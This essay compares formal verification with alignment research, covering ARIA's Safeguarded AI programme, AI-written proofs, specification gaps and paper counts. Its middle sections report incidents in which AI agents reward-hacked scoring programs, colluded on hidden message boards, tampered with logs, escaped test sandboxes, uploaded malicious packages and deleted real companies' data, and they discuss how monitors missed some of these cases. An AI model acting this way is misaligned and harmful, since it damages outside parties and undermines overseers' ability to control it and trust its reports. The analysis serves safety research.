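The broad version the critics describe also appears in the framework, where one example is an agent that verifies whether the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence is below a set limit. Ammann defends an intermediate version. She suggests that, to show a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and show that none lets the virus in. She accepts that this test would also exclude some useful gene therapies and that it is too hard at present.

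Persuasion is harder still. Dickson points out that a chatbot's answer may end up in a speech or an email to anyone in the world, and that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Ammann concedes this and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It suits electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that science understands well.

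Yet she also wants it to contain AI that is dangerous to talk to because such AI can exploit human psychology. Her solution is to let the AI convey almost no information. Suppose a task has exactly one correct answer, and the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other exists. It can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,023 answers were acceptable, the AI could choose among 1,024 options, counting refusal, and could hide a 10-bit message in its choice. A reader of her reply asked what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks with a provably unique solution. The share is probably small, since most plans, designs and texts have many acceptable versions.

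Hatfield-Dodds later complained that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. This fairly describes the gap in the proposal. Ammann acknowledges that the method would not align a highly capable AI's goals, but she argues that many narrow applications, above all in protecting infrastructure, would together reduce the danger considerably.

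The two sides disagree least about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified programs, but not as a substitute for other safety work. He warns that an AI confined to a tool's role won't stay in it, because anybody can ask it for the best next action and run the answers in a loop. Omohundro accepts that this is easy, and concludes that infrastructure must withstand AI agents that nobody controls. The guarantee then applies to the systems an AI might attack instead of to the AI. ARIA's programme later moved in the same direction.

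### The original British plan

ARIA published its first thesis for the programme, Safeguarded AI, in early 2024. Work began that summer under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in a safety-critical industry under a mathematical guarantee. A successful demonstration would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

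| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | the same, with a wider scope and an extra £18 million |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the AI that would use the tools | cancelled |
| Applications | energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications and similar fields | cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
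| Wider aim | agreement that powerful AI must go through gatekeepers | a society that can better withstand attacks and failures |

ARIA ended the machine-learning track abruptly. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the skills that the £18 million was meant to develop. When applications were about to close, he told colleagues he would probably select nobody. The agency's chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop, and they did.

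ARIA then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems, although the first-phase projects continue. It explains why on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The agency had hoped to offer a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. It now believes that progress has falsified a hypothesis central to the original plan, that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can get the same abilities without one.

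### The 2026 thesis

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became technical adviser. Her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, starts from a different problem: AI agents write software much faster than anyone can check it. She explains that she changed the starting point because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

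The money from the cancelled track goes to an open-source set of tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified work. Some funded teams are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that engineers now describe in incompatible ways, such as Petri nets, differential equations and Markov processes. They are using category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures fit together. Others are designing a database that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof and can also store neural certificates. Other teams are studying how people can audit specifications and whose views on acceptable risk those specifications should express.

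The first application is cybersecurity. One early idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann cites the American drone programme and seL4 as evidence that verified software can resist expert attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who set up the drone programme, now runs ARIA.

A first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026, with one track for teams that build and verify components and another for a team that attacks them. As of early December, ARIA had not announced the winners on its programme page, but it had opened a rolling call for more builders. These builders will work in eight-week sprints and hand each verified system to the attackers. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through this call.

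### Dependence on alignment

The programme gave up its own machine-learning track and so came to depend on AI models that other organisations train. A proof checker will reject any false proofs these models write. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use the tools in training, because a model can cheat a set of test cases more easily than it can cheat a proof covering every case.

The checker cannot establish whether the specification is right. Suppose an AI helper writes a rule that a firewall must block every new connection without a valid key, but leaves out connections that resume after an interruption. The proof could be valid and an attacker could still get in through a resumed connection. A person has to notice the gap, which would be harder if the AI had reason to hide it. Ammann recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions.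 One of her open questions is how much AI can help the programme, which she says "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is monitoring whether alignment methods continue to work as models improve, and whether it can assume that the leading models will remain steerable until 2030.

The thesis ends with a reading list of 17 works, covering AI progress, automated theorem proving, category theory, neural certificates and verified software, including classics such as CompCert. None is about training models to pursue the intended goals or interpreting models to find out what goals they have, even though the programme names alignment as something its success depends on. The closest work is a paper on models that learn to prove individual answers correct. The list is short and selective, so it is weak evidence of what the staff have read.

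### The change of plan as evidence

ARIA cancelled the central experiment before any team had put a physical system under the control of an advanced AI with the full combination of world model, specification and verifier. The programme has therefore produced no result on whether the combination works. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson cannot count the cancellation as a failed trial, and supporters still lack the demonstration requested of them.

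The change counts against several assumptions in the 2024 plan. Dalrymple underestimated how fast AI would advance, and ARIA expected tighter control over dangerous models and better prospects for agreement between governments. These assumptions were about timing and politics, but they matter to the safety case because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI if the AI's owner doesn't use one.

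The move to cybersecurity is harder to interpret. The critics always expected verification to work best on software, since a program's "world" consists largely of other software with known rules. Trouble with physical models could therefore explain the move, but so could a wish for quick results against a growing threat, which is the explanation ARIA gives. The agency has an interest in presenting its decision as a response to events, but nothing it has published points to a technical failure. Tegmark (2025), who did not have ARIA's budget to consider, made a similar move in a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, proposing to use powerful networks to write verified code instead of deploying them directly.

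Evidence about physical systems may still come from the first-phase projects. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. It is now working with industrial partners on tools to get drugs delivered on time. A useful test would compare the failure rate proved in such a tool's model with the rate the partners then observe.

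A much smaller test is Hatfield-Dodds's bet with one of the framework's authors that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked. To stay in the bet, the framework's supporters need a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Experts would then have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. That author later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project combining software and physical hardware had started in the preceding six months.

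## Case reports from 2025 and 2026: AI-written proofs and agents that left their test environments

Proofs about pure software, which need no model of the physical world, became much easier to produce in 2026 because AI models had learned to write them. In the same year, AI agents broke into outside companies' computers during tests run by the agents' developers. These cases are documented well enough to examine which faults a proof would have caught and which needed the methods of alignment researchers.

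### Proofs for 123 libraries

For years the seL4 kernel was the standard example of why so few engineers proved their software correct. Its proof took 20 person-years. Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and writing the kernel. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because a language model can keep trying until the proof checker accepts its work. When Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was new, it could already complete many complex proof steps, but Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent still needed a human "project manager".

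Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier worked on compact proofs about small transformers, were among the authors.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs enormous numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes, a technique called fuzzing. Each library has small test programs that pass it an input. The team turned each test program P into a specification of the form

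for every input x under 64 MB, P exits normally when run on x

A normal exit means no crash, no memory error such as reading past the end of a list, and no failed assertion (a check programmers wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs assume a particular model of the processor and of Linux.

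Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in the French proof assistant Rocq. The proofs are about compiled machine code, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical size of 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A proof cannot succeed if the program has a relevant bug, and while working on the proofs Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

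Comparing this with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new proofs look more impressive than they are, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel meets a full specification, whereas proving a normal exit is closer to what Astrée did for Airbus's flight control software. But the 123 libraries, unlike Airbus's mostly generated code, are ordinary programs whose authors never planned for a proof. Finished code is probably still harder to verify, as the DARPA researchers warned, but verifying it is now feasible.

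A library can exit normally and still accept the wrong password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and explains that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. The October proofs also cover only single-threaded test programs and the code those programs reach, and they apply to RISC-V, a processor design that few servers or PCs use. A compiler produces different instructions for the more common x86 processors, so the bug fixes carry over but the proofs do not. That gap may close, since a week later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux.

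The specifications took so little effort to write because "do not crash" applies to every program, much as local robustness applies to every image classifier. Nobody had to decide what each library was for. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's compression code follows the zlib standard, but in that case engineers had published the specification decades earlier.

### A messaging protocol and a theorem

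Google DeepMind took on a harder specification in November. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the reference software for Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again after a temporary theft. Stating such properties requires describing what an attacker can do and what counts as learning a secret.

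An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean with a person's guidance, and other agents then worked on the proofs without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million".

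Nobody has to read those lines, but people do have to trust the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions they depend on, which is more than twice the length of seL4's C code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) also points out that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

Fermat's Last Theorem has a short specification: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort since 2024 to write a machine-checked proof in Lean, but Claude finished one first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what the theorem states,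 so all the difficulty was in the proof, whereas the harder part with software is usually deciding what to specify.

### What the user meant

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. His example is a request to remove the duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. A language model will typically write a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4], but the user may have wanted only the numbers that occur once, [1, 3, 4]. Either program can be proved correct against its own specification, but only the user can say which specification is right.

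Experts overlook such gaps too. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and none to occur twice. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, just as a gate that never opens satisfies the safety rule at the level crossing.

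Lahiri found the fault with an automatic method that alters a known correct answer and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct answer is [2, 3], but the specification also accepts the empty list, so it is too weak. The repaired version requires an element to be in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists, which excludes the empty list. It still accepts [3, 2], and the user again has to decide whether the order matters.

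AI can help with specification. Conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection from Java projects. A tool called TiCoder shows users examples for which candidate programs give different results and asks which result they want. When fifteen professional developers used it, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that the right questions can make specification easier. A person must still consider each question, whereas producing more proofs requires only more computing.

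Engineers can also reuse one specification for many tasks. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, people defined once what counts as a correct translation from Rocq to Lean, and AI then produced verified translations 350 times faster than manual verification would have. This works for translation because the original text determines what the translation must mean, but it would not help with a new product whose users disagree about what it should do.

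Some verification practitioners have reached a similar conclusion. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model describe some of his company's software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome the result but write that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct, because the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Their employer sells help with both. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues more generally that definitions and models need outside review even though proofs do not. Readers used to assume that a verified compiler or kernel had worthwhile properties because specialists had reviewed it and built on it for years. Nobody can review the new volume of proofs that way, so Keles wants engineers to name the properties they proved instead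 of calling software "formally verified".

*The Prover Is the Judge* (July 2026) takes a practical approach to the same weakness. AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of Ada with British origins, and a prover checks it. The software is then run on published test cases, tested for whether it can communicate with independently written programs, and timed to see whether its running times leak secrets. If an agent misreads a standard and puts the same mistake into both the program and its specification, the proof will succeed, but the program may fail to communicate with others.

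### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A proof checker is also a scoring program, so an AI agent might try to fool it instead of finding a valid proof. Keles mentions that mathematicians already discuss whether a model could have exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. That worry became somewhat more credible in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving cybersecurity tasks instead broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

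Two Berkeley organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings for 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment), used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat at the tasks. They then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports over 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack. The agents' apparent motive was to learn how the scoring worked. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to join.

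This is reward hacking. A small proof kernel is much harder to exploit than a benchmark's scoring program. But the kernel does not protect the specification, and an agent that helps write the specification could make it easier to satisfy. Google DeepMind avoids the simplest version of this problem by having people approve the specification before the proving agents start.

### Claude in other people's systems

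In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. Each model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. Its instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests.

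Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from earlier points, it carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

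### Isolation as a property to prove

Isolation is easy to specify as a requirement that no chain of permitted connections lead from the test machine to a computer outside the test. Checking this requirement involves a search like the one in the level crossing example. Suppose the test machine may contact a file server, and the file server may contact the internet to fetch updates. Each permission looks harmless on its own, but a search finds and prints the path from the test machine through the file server to the internet.

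Such a check would have caught the open connection in the Claude tests if it had used the network's actual settings. A much simpler check, such as trying to open an outside web page before the test began, would also have caught it. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. The incidents therefore support the case for routine checks more than the case for formal proof.

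OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). When agents look for weaknesses, the software that isolates them must withstand attack as well as be set up correctly, and verified kernels are built to do so. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, completed a proof that the seL4 kernel on 64-bit Arm processors prevents programs from learning information without authorisation. Two agents in separate seL4 partitions could not share a message board unless their permissions allowed it. The proof does not cover signals hidden in the timing of operations. Agents may also need to share a service for their work, and the kernel cannot judge what they send through it.

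Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the model was not isolated from the internet, even a perfect proof about the network would not have prevented these actions.

### Evidence the models discounted

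Anthropic first explained its incidents as operational failures in which the models believed the internet was a simulation. The September assessment withdrew much of that explanation. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only 1% of its steps.

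Anthropic then reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns that mentioned it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. Telling the model outright that the computer was live on the public internet did stop the upload by the original route. A reminder to attack only named systems stopped 90% of reruns when it came right before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

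Probability theory offers a standard for such reasoning. Asked by researchers how likely its target was to be real, Mythos 5 once answered 5%. Two independent observations, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, should raise that probability to 84%, by moving the odds from 5:95 to 500:95. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite the 5%, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%.

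A verifier could check that arithmetic, but somebody would have to supply how likely each observation would be in a simulation and find out what the model believes, which may differ from what it writes. No existing specification covers this. *Agents as Software* (2026), which urges engineers to write specifications for AI agents, calls current agent programming "only partially specified". Engineers could write a narrower rule, enforced by a shield, that lets an agent contact only systems on an approved list. This rule would have stopped Opus 4.7 whatever it believed, but it is of little use when the job requires the open internet.

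Alignment researchers did not predict the behaviour either. Anthropic's pre-release tests showed no sign of misalignment this severe, and had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. In trials on the recorded incidents, Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic already knew what to look for when it ran these trials.

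| Case | What a proof can catch | What it misses | What alignment methods can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | crashes and memory errors within the bounds | logic bugs | watching for AI that weakens a specification |
| Signal | breaches of the stated secrecy properties | errors in the trusted 26,000 lines | the same |
| OpenAI agents | escape from a sandbox, unauthorised channels between agents | the decision to cheat and attack | tests for reward hacking, monitoring of messages |
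| Claude, four incidents | the open connection | discounted evidence, recklessness | live monitors, experiments on the causes |
| Claude at the AI Security Institute | nothing, since access was deliberate | the unauthorised actions | live monitors, better training |

### How far the incidents generalise

The incidents show that capable models from two companies can leave their test environments, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic found the first three incidents, comprising six runs, among about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. That is one run in 23,500, but nobody knows how many of the others presented a similar opportunity. The company later searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, though most models in ordinary work have no instruction to attack anything. All four Claude incidents happened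 with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

Simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident are less realistic, but they let researchers measure how often models act harmfully. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulations, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated.

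The companies' early accounts were also unreliable. OpenAI first reported, according to The Decoder, that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but the later investigation pointed to curiosity about the scoring. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were falsified. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can rerun Lean on the published proofs about Signal and Fermat's theorem. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute the company's reading of that one case.

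METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the behaviour is probably not limited to one company's training or one partner's faulty tests. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Estimating how often agents misbehave would also require a record of the times they could have misbehaved but did not.

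## Counting papers: how separate the communities are

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published large machine-checked proofs in 2026. Two years earlier, the leading AI companies' safety research included almost no formal proofs. Several groups have counted safety papers by topic, co-author or country, but none set out to compare verification researchers with alignment researchers. Any conclusion about the two communities drawn from these counts therefore depends heavily on which papers each group included.

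### What the companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and if it could help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Faulty code had left some papers out of the first version of the study. The corrected version of September 2024 gives these totals:

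| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Simple models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of several AI systems together | 0 | 0% |
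| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% |

Formal proofs belong under "safety by design", which includes guaranteed safe AI. But the category also includes attempts to define concepts such as agency rigorously and to model AI on the human brain, so the two papers might not contain a proof. A paper that proved a network robust might instead have been classified under robustness. The share of formal proofs was clearly small, but it could be higher or lower than 3%.

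Such a count can miss a lot. One of the counts is zero even though DeepMind had published tests of how AI agents cooperate, which Delaney and colleagues knew about. Those papers were excluded for reasons such as having a first author from elsewhere or a title without the right search terms. The count also leaves out research that the companies did not publish.

### What the companies stood to gain

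To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also considered how much each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, and make its products more useful.

| | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | fewer offensive answers | fewer answers that break the law | large and quick, because models respond to requests better |
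| Interpretability | little with customers, more with technical recruits | helps if laws demand explanations, but may also bring such laws closer | indirect, through better understanding of models |
| Safety by design | little, because the work is speculative and long-term | governments can hardly require it before it works | little while existing methods keep improving; provably safe systems may at first be less capable |

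They expected companies to keep neglecting safety-by-design approaches, and thought progress might depend on governments, charities and universities. They also noted that ARIA's £59 million would bring guaranteed safe AI plenty of attention anyway.

This explanation is inferred from incentives, not from evidence of what managers decided. It accounts well for the papers on human feedback but less well for those on interpretability, whose commercial benefit is uncertain. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may be the reason.

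Since then, companies have acted more in line with their incentives than with the forecast. They took up formal proof, but used it to prove properties of software such as Signal's, not of their own models. A model that can write verified programs is a more useful product, so this research is commercially worthwhile in a way that safety by design was not in 2024.

A later count by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covers January 2020 to March 2025 and adds Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, kept 1,178 on safety and reliability, and had a language model sort them into eight categories. Company research focused increasingly on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk areas of actual use, such as medicine, finance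 and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish findings that could hurt its sales or help someone sue it.

None of the eight categories is for verification. The sample includes all the research Anthropic and OpenAI published on their own websites, but other papers needed a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. That requirement excludes most proofs about controllers and small networks. The sample also includes no European university, so it cannot be used to compare the continents.

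Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities. But they add that researchers constantly move back and forth between the two, so ideas can spread between groups that seldom write papers together.

### Who writes with whom

The best-known figure on separation comes from Roytburg and Miller, who studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, labelled authors based on their papers, and linked co-authors. They report that 83.1% of collaborations are within safety or within ethics.

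That number covers less than it seems to. They also report that safety specialists keep 73.5% of their collaborations within safety, and ethics specialists 68.2% within ethics. An overall figure higher than both looks odd, but it works out exactly if the calculation ignores everyone with a mixed label. For every link between the two fields, there are then 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, and

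(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, so the figure almost certainly describes collaborations among the other half, who had specialised in one field. If those specialists had chosen partners at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a field, so their preference for their own field is still strong.

Another of their results points to a milder divide. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs. That is less than the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics specialists. By this measure, ethics specialists are no farther from safety specialists than from one another.

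Roytburg and Miller's study cannot measure the split between verification and alignment. It covers the big conferences on machine learning and language processing, plus three on ethics or trustworthy machine learning, but none of the main conferences on verification, logic or neurosymbolic AI. Some work from those fields appears at the general conferences, but the study's safety keywords include "formal verification" and "mathematical guarantees", so a paper by a verification researcher and an alignment researcher would probably count as a collaboration within safety.

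### Where verification papers end up

Silva and Oduro (2026) asked in *Whose Safety?* whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, using 69,290 papers from nine of the same conferences and one more. None of the safety papers names a Black community in its abstract. The sample also gives the most recent picture of the field's topics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. A language model sorted the 2,182 safety papers into 19 subdomains. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training together account for 72% of these papers.

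No subdomain is dedicated to verification. Silva and Oduro count robustness as safety if the system is a language model or an agent, but they class the robustness of narrow systems, such as image classifiers, separately, as reliability. Many of the networks in the 2026 verification competition would therefore fall outside the safety count.

Only 28 papers in the same count deal with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, the topics alignment researchers talk about most. Much of that research comes out as preprints, company reports and forum posts, so a count of conference papers can make both communities look smaller than they are.

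Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. They looked for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", followed up references from 11 influential works, and ended with 383 papers. They then sorted these into ten types of method. Verification has no type of its own and is spread over two:

- "Theoretical algorithms" (34 papers, 8.9%) typically come with proofs, for example of error bounds or Lyapunov functions.
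- "Analysis frameworks" (48 papers, 12.5%) include verification procedures, but also benchmarks and datasets.

Interpretability accounted for 21 of the peer-reviewed papers, or 5.5%, compared with 24% of papers from the three companies. Papers with proofs were at least as common as interpretability papers in the peer-reviewed literature, but at the companies, interpretability papers outnumbered safety-by-design papers by almost ten to one.

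Part of that contrast comes from the sampling. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish and debate, and included preprints only if they found them through references. They acknowledge that this omits a significant part of the field. Verification researchers normally publish in peer-reviewed venues, so the restriction makes verification look larger relative to alignment. Two other choices make it look smaller. The search terms did not include "verify" or "prove", and the reviewers rejected papers about a single application, which would exclude many proofs about trains or aircraft.

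In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh uses the review to argue that policymakers should treat AI safety as a new branch of safety engineering and not mainly as a defence against extinction. She reports that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. This describes the sample fairly, but the search was likely to produce that result because "robust" is an engineering term and much of the debate about extinction takes place on the forums.

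*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2026) fixes some of this by adding 1,397 papers from 35 research organisations and various individuals. Many are preprints, but there are still no blog posts. The paper lists "error bounds and formal verification" as one of 70 kinds of safety measure, under monitoring and evaluation, where it is among the more common. The organisations include Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research but none of the European groups that entered the verification competition, so the larger sample improves coverage of alignment much more than coverage of verification.

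### Country shares

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington, counts safety articles by the countries where their authors work. These are its figures for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles | Share of all safety articles | Share of highly cited ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
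| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | outside the top ten |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 2% |

The four European shares add up to 13%, but Europe's actual share could be higher or lower. An article counts once for every country with an author, so a paper by researchers in Munich, Oxford and Paris adds one to the German, British and French totals. If every British, French and Italian article also had a German co-author, the four countries' combined share would be only 5%. The sum also leaves out every smaller country, including Switzerland, the Netherlands and Austria, and some articles have no information about where their authors work.

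An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, did count Europe as a whole. It put the share of articles with European authors at 18% for 2018 to 2023, compared with 30% for American and 12% for Chinese authors. That 18% can't be compared directly with the newer 21% for the United States, because ETO's data or its method of selecting articles must have changed between editions. Thirty per cent of the roughly 45,000 articles in the earlier edition is about 13,500 American articles, which is more than the later edition has, even though the two periods share five years and the field was growing fast.

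The shares also do not show what kind of safety research each country does. ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as any research on making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability, robustness, alignment and the verification of AI systems in use. A German paper on unfair hiring software counts the same as one that proves a controller safe, and a proof about ordinary software does not count. The Technical University of Munich, where researchers develop both Isabelle and the network verifier CORA, is the only European institution among the ten with the most articles. Its 340 articles cover every topic in the definition, so the total does not measure its work on proofs.

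### The missing citation count

Whether researchers read each other's work is a more basic question than whether they write papers together, but a literature search found no study that counts citations between alignment research and either verification or neurosymbolic research. The nearest evidence is about methods and comes from a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which compared alignment papers with the norms of safety engineering. It found no worst-case evaluation in its papers on human feedback or interpretability, whereas verification researchers try to prove things about the worst case.

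Individual reading lists also suggest that the communities are separate. For example, the overview of reasoning shortcuts mentions neither reward hacking nor goal misgeneralisation. But there are also examples of contact, such as the compact proofs built from interpretability research. Only a systematic count could establish whether separation or contact is typical.

Such a study would need three sets of papers. The verification set could come from conferences such as CAV and TACAS, and the neurosymbolic set from the NeSy series. The alignment set would have to include preprints, company reports and forum posts. Collecting those would take some manual work, because OpenAlex, a large open database of research, contained no Anthropic papers when Strauss and colleagues used it.

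For any two fields A and B, the researchers could then calculate

ratio = (references from A to B) / (all references in A × B's share of the papers A could have cited)

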